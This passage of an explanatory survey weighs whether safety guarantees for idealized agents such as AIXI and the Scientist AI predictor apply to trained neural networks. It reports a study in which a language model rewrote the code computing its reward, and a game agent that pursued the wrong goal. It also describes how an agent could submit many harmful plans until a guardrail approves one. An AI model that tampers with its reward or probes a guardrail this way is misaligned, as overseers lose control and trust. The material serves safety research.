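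| Theory | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.000001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.3 |

If the remaining theories are all below 0.001 and predict no harm, the average risk is about 0.0007, while the cautious bound is 0.3. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 0.01 would allow this action if it used the average but block it if it used the bound.

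This guarantee can tolerate some error in the posteriors. If every estimate is within a factor of 10 of the exact value, lowering the cut-off from 0.001 to 0.0001 ensures that the true theory is still included. But the error has to be bounded as a ratio, even for unlikely theories. For example, dropping theory C changes the posterior by only 0.002 but lowers the bound from 0.3 to 0.001. Somebody also has to choose a lower limit for the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true.

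### Scientist AI and the claim that more computation helps

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building a system called Scientist AI around such a predictor. It would explain and forecast the world without goals of its own, and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as a bet that growing capability can be directed toward explanation instead of open-ended agency.

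*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for such a predictor. The training data distinguish facts from reports, so "the Earth is flat" appears only as a claim made by a particular source. The predictor learns to approximate the posterior given a fixed set of data, and training must never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. A guardrail then withholds any answer that, by the predictor's estimate, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

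The argument separates two kinds of error. The exact posterior may be wrong about the world, which more data can help correct. The predictor may also approximate that posterior poorly, and more computation can reduce this error. If the exact posterior is safe with its guardrail, more computation therefore brings the system closer to a safe one, whereas it gives a reward maximizer with a flawed reward more ways to exploit the flaw.

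Safety in the limit leaves open whether training passes through dangerous predictors on the way. The main theorem addresses this by grouping all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior:

$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

$R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a fraction. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million at every step of training.

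The proof takes a few lines, but the guarantee depends on the two numbers, which Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute directly in practice. They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to allow such harm. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They present this only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Neural networks reuse what they learn, so misunderstanding one kind of manipulation could cause all 10,000 mistakes, and the chance would then be nearer 1%.

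They expect $C$ to be small because training has no signal that favours harmful consequences. Tests could show that either estimate is too optimistic, by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but finding none wouldn't establish the bound.

The ideal also needs an assumption, because even the exact posterior could approve many answers that are individually acceptable but harmful together. If each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a disaster, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the guarded system is safe over its whole period of use. They measure that safety by the posterior's estimate of harm, so the theorem, unlike the 2024 results, doesn't bound the true risk. Their guardrail also uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, which would be 0.0007 in the example with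 three theories.

More computation makes the predictor's errors rare on typical questions, but an agent looking for a way past the guardrail will ask unusual ones. If the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million, an agent that submits a million independent harmful plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a model more powerful than the filter. It adds that if the Scientist AI were as capable as the untrusted model, there would be little reason to use the untrusted model.

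In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the system's answers may leave out things it has learned but won't be deliberately false, so people can trust it when its confidence is high. A guardrail can therefore work if it blocks actions whenever the predictor is uncertain, though it will also block many harmless ones. This assumes that doing nothing is safe, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true.

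LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, describes the 2026 argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and covers one risk, that the predictor develops hidden goals. The paper specifies what the data processing must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and it rules out starting from an existing language model. It still suggests fine-tuning one as an experiment, to see whether the method makes the model safer and more accurate.

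## Judging whether a result about an ideal agent applies to a trained neural network

A mathematician can compare the definition of AIXItl or Monte Carlo AIXI with AIXI's, piece by piece. A trained neural network has no such definition, because engineers choose its architecture and data, and a training algorithm then adjusts billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well. The network may behave like an ideal agent, but nobody designed it as a simplified version of one. Theorists disagree about whether proofs about ideal agents are useful for such systems.

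### Solving the problem with unlimited computation first

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends unbounded analysis, which means working out how a program would behave with as much computing power as it needed. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move in chess follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. The search is finite, but far too long to run. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

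Yudkowsky concludes that a solution requiring unlimited computing power can be decades away from a practical one, but that people who lack even the unlimited version don't yet understand the task. If they can't solve a problem with infinite computing power, they can't solve it with less. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be safe on an impossibly large computer, so on this view faster algorithms are not the main thing missing. AIXI's exact definition also let people show precisely how a powerful agent could go wrong.

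Unbounded analysis can assume away the hard part of a problem, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. For example, suppose an agent has to check a successor before building it, and the theory lets it simulate the successor exactly. The agent must then be larger than the successor. This rules out the interesting case, where the successor is more capable.

The history of chess supports using analysis that assumes unlimited computation to understand a task, but not to get guarantees about programs with limited computation. A perfect player never turns a drawn position into a lost one, but Deep Blue almost certainly did in 1997, since it lost the first game of the match it went on to win.

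### The claim that learning agents approach AIXI

AIXI Labs, a small London nonprofit with Hutter as its research director, develops safety methods for variants of AIXI and aims to adapt the best of them to agents built on language models. *Announcing AIXI Labs* bases this work on the belief that reinforcement learners which keep learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but says this claim needs to be made more rigorous. Open questions include how limits on computation and model size affect a learner's preference for simple explanations, and how to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

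Cole Wyeth argues for comparing AIXI with language models in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. AIXI plans with a learned predictive model to maximize a reward signal. Language models have counterparts to the predictive model and the reward. Training on text gives developers a predictor whose probabilities they can read, though they barely understand its inner workings, and reinforcement learning supplies the reward. Planning matches least well, because reinforcement learning adjusts what a network tends to do and may not produce a separate planning step that anyone can inspect.

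Wyeth expects statements about AIXI to hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best, and therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that are robust to constant factors. If an ideal agent's average regret shrinks to zero, a network with 50 times as much regret also has average regret that shrinks to zero. But if a theorem limits the chance of a disaster to 1%, a factor of 50 raises the limit to 50%. Wyeth thinks such factors would probably ruin any attempt to give an agent exactly the right values, and finds it more promising to aim for a system that does limited damage while it keeps asking people to clarify its goals.

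One critic of the programme replies that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face, because AIXI maximizes reward, whereas developers use reward to produce behaviour they want. Developers have settled on short training episodes partly because rewards for short tasks are easier to judge. If they abandon any method whose reward stops producing useful behaviour, their systems could become much more capable without becoming more like AIXI. Wyeth expects companies to want agents that keep learning during tasks that last for weeks, which would make them more like AIXI.

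### Whether the ideal explains why a practical agent works

A more fundamental objection comes from an online discussion of agents that are part of their own environment. Theories like Solomonoff's define the ideal as a search through all the strategies somebody could run, favouring the best of them, but nobody could run the search itself. For example, Solomonoff's method combines computable predictors but is uncomputable. Similarly, the logical induction algorithm withstands every polynomial-time trader but takes far more than polynomial time.

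Any machine people build is a single practical strategy, and if it averages over models or prefers simple ones, it does so inside that one program. The critic concludes that the theory describes only the extra advantage of doing these things on a scale no machine can manage. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consulted every possible player and weighted their advice by past results. But the strong player consults nobody, so the comparison doesn't explain their skill.

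The critic illustrates the point with series for π. Leibniz's and Ramanujan's are good examples:

$$\frac{\pi}{4}=1-\frac13+\frac15-\frac17+\cdots\qquad\quad\frac1\pi=\frac{2\sqrt2}{9801}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(4k)!\,(1103+26390k)}{(k!)^4\,396^{4k}}$$

Ten terms of Leibniz's series for π give 3.04, while one term of Ramanujan's gives 3.1415927. Both calculations cut short a series that converges to π, so the difference in accuracy comes from the choice of series. Similarly, AIXItl and Monte Carlo AIXI are both approximations of AIXI, but only Monte Carlo AIXI is fast enough to use.

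Other people in the discussion defended the ideal. One said that engineers often start from an exact but impractical method and add assumptions until it runs. For example, it is hard to work out how a depth camera is moving, but engineers can do it quickly by assuming that successive images differ mainly by simple transformations such as shifts and rotations. If the method fails, they know which assumptions to check. The same person said the critic was confusing behaviour with implementation, since a network can approximate a function's outputs while computing them quite differently. Another said that searching a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions is a decent way to play chess, and that solutions to very general problems tend to look like search. The critic answered that none of this explains why one shortened search works well and another badly.

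The objection is strong against explaining a network's success by calling it an approximation of AIXI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. AIXItl's computation doubles with each extra bit of program length. Ten years of such growth would therefore let it search programs only 33 bits longer, about four characters of text, so networks must be improving for some other reason.

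The objection matters less for safety proofs, because they don't require an explanation of why a network works. If a network's outputs provably stay within a stated distance of an ideal agent's, the consequences of that distance hold regardless of what happens inside the network.

### Building the limits into the definition

One can also define the ideal so that a real machine can reach it. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that a particular machine can run:

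$$\ell^*=\arg\max_{\ell\in\mathcal L_M}V(\ell,M,E)$$

Here $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on machine $M$, and $V$ is the expected value of running program $\ell$ on $M$ in environments $E$. Slow computation lowers a program's value because the environment keeps changing while the program runs.

Finding the best program is usually too hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets this standard if, once the problems are complex enough, it does at least as well on a machine faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. For example, suppose an agent must answer before an unknown deadline, and its designers have a good procedure for any fixed amount of time. The agent can run the procedure for 1 second, then start again with 2 seconds, then 4, and so on. On a machine four times as fast, the agent will always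 have finished a run at least as long as the one it would have chosen if it had known the deadline.

A factor of four may be too much for safety, as it would be for a car's emergency brakes. Bounded optimality also doesn't correct a flawed reward, because the best program for maximizing that reward will exploit the flaw as well as its machine allows.

In the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy starts from AIXI and tries to build a mathematical theory of agents without its unrealistic assumptions. One aim is to find a prior rich enough to describe the real world that still lets a fast algorithm learn and plan almost optimally. Fast algorithms exist for environments with few states, but an environment of 20 objects with ten possible states each has $10^{20}$ states. Kosoy is therefore looking for languages that describe large environments in terms of simpler parts. In one candidate, the time needed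 to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the length of the description.

Even without traps or limits on computation, some simple environments take very long to learn. For example, an agent might face a lock with a 20-bit password that it can keep trying to guess. A short program describes this world, and the agent is never more than about 20 steps from opening the lock, but it will need about half a million attempts on average. A guarantee of fast learning has to exclude such worlds. Kosoy also drops the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly true, and instead allows a hypothesis to be a set of environments. The agent then prepares for the worst environment in the set.

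Kosoy says most of this work remains to be done, but finds it plausible that deep learning already uses something like the prior the agenda is looking for. Wyeth and Ebtekar object that requiring fast algorithms with worst-case proofs is too restrictive, because AI has succeeded by using learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case. They want a theory that describes deep learning, and they think a theory built on such algorithms would have to replace it.

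### Does the network predict like the ideal?

Training could produce an ideal predictor. Suppose a trainer repeatedly picks a program at random, using the universal prior's weights, and has a network predict the program's output one symbol at a time. The penalty for each prediction is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct symbol. The predictor with the lowest average penalty is the universal prior's mixture. A perfectly trained network would therefore match Solomonoff's method, updating on evidence as it read each sequence even though its weights no longer changed.

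Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried a practical version of this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They trained networks on the outputs of random programs, written in a tiny language that can express any computation and run with a time limit. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses a similar language, in which every string of instructions runs without errors, and trains a generator to choose the programs. The programs also read random input, so each can represent a probability distribution rather than just one fixed sequence.

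In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) describe the networks in both projects as generalizing strongly to new inputs, but argue that the training data can't be the whole reason. Suppose someone has to learn a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Then $19^{16}$ functions still fit, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each possible value. Most people guess that 0 goes to 0, but the data alone don't favour that guess. Similarly, a network's training data don't determine its behaviour on new inputs, even if the data come from a universal prior. Something in the network or the training algorithm has to favour some continuations over others.

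There is some evidence that this built-in preference is for simplicity. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could compute. Narrow networks can represent small circuits, which are related to short programs but not the same. Ebtekar and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the preference extends to all short programs or what it means for practical training methods.

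*Solomonoff induction* (2026) expresses doubt that Solomonoff's theory will explain what networks learn, because it leaves open which kinds of data suit a given network's assumptions. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that low log loss doesn't show that a network weights programs as the universal prior does. This is a fair criticism of claims about commercial language models, whose developers train them mostly on text, not on the outputs of random programs. Genewein and colleagues add that one should compare a trained model with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data.

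Suppose, though, that a network is provably close to the ideal mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what follows. Let the KL divergence of the network from the mixture be at most $\eta$ bits in total, and let the true world have prior weight $w$. Add up the squared errors in the network's probabilities over all time. The total is at most

$$\ln 2\,\Big(\sqrt{\log_2(1/w)}+\sqrt{\eta/w}\,\Big)^2$$

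If $w$ is one in a million, this is about 14 when $\eta$ is zero and about 71,000 when $\eta$ is 0.1. But averaged over all worlds according to their prior weights, a divergence of 0.1 bits adds at most 0.07 to the total error.

The large number is not due to a loose proof. Suppose a sequence of symbols always comes before a pump failure and has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. A network could predict exactly like the mixture everywhere else but, after this sequence, give 50–50 odds for each of the next 100,000 binary symbols. Each of those predictions adds at most one bit to the divergence, but the sequence occurs only one time in a million, so the total is at most 0.1 bits. The network would do almost perfectly on any test of average performance but be useless when the pump was about to fail.

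Li and Teng also show how to reduce this risk. If a tenth of the training data comes from an important family of worlds, and the network is within 0.1 bits of the new mixture, its average error on that family is at most about 5.5 higher than an ideal specialist's. This supports training on rare but dangerous situations, though designers can include only those they have thought of.

Li and Teng's results cover a predictor that observes a sequence without influencing it. An agent that plans with the network's predictions could do worse, because it would also be subject to the optimizer's curse.

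### Does the network pursue the reward it was trained on?

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, whereas training a neural network uses reward to adjust the weights so that behaviour that earned reward becomes more likely. The researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward therefore shapes a network's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. Any goal that led to high reward during training could have produced the same behaviour.

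In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its skills while pursuing something other than the coin. The failure became less common when they varied the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels.

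Wyeth describes three ways in which a much more capable system could stop pursuing reward:

- After training ends, rewards may no longer change its weights, and whatever it had been optimizing may no longer make sense.
- As it becomes more capable, it may reflect on itself and stop caring about reward, but continue to earn it until it has a chance to act on other goals.
- It may have pursued a substitute from the start, one that matched reward closely until the world changed.

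Wyeth takes the second and especially the third possibility less seriously than before. A capable system has had to earn reward across a huge range of tasks and several changes of setting, and people worry about such systems because they generalize well. Wyeth asks why a new year or a new president would disrupt such a system's goals but not its abilities. The agent in the coin game is a counterexample, although its training was much narrower. Wyeth's argument is more plausible for goals tested often in training than for those tested only in rare situations, where a wrong goal would have barely reduced the system's reward.

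In a more direct test at Anthropic in 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had not been trained to. An agent that understood the situation and cared only about reward would have rewritten the code almost every time. This model was therefore not a pure reward maximizer, but its training had given it some tendency to tamper.

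If a network doesn't pursue reward, theorems about reward maximizers may overstate or understate its danger. The network might not try to seize its reward button, but a safety method that works by making the agent expect a large loss of reward, like Ebtekar and Cohen's, might not restrain it.

Behaviour alone may not show whether a network has a wrong goal or a wrong belief. Wyeth notes that AIXI could give too much prior weight to a strange hypothesis about where its rewards come from. It would still be maximizing expected reward, but an observer might think it had adopted another goal.

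### Does the gap shrink with scale?

We can measure which of two networks is closer to Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor, though nobody can calculate how far either is from it. Li and Teng note that a network's expected log loss on data from a mixture equals the mixture's entropy, which is the same for every network, plus the KL divergence of the network from the mixture. So if a larger network's expected loss is 3 bits lower per sequence than a smaller one's, its divergence is also exactly 3 bits lower.

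If modern cryptography is secure, the gap can't shrink to zero on all data. Genewein and colleagues think that training ever larger predictors and adding planning might be enough to reach superintelligence, but they call the arguments for this incomplete. They point out that current models still have trouble learning continuously, using very long contexts and planning reliably. They also leave open how far reinforcement learning teaches a network to plan internally.

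There is no measure like log loss for how close a network's goal is to the one its designers intended. A larger network might model its reward better and still pursue something else, so a falling prediction error is not evidence that the goal is getting closer.

Even for predictions, reducing the average divergence may not be enough to guarantee safety. In the pump example, halving the divergence only shortens the run of useless predictions from 100,000 to 50,000. Ruling out even one useless prediction would require a divergence below a millionth of a bit, which no average over a realistic number of test sequences could confirm. Engineers would have to test the network on the sequences that come before a pump failure.
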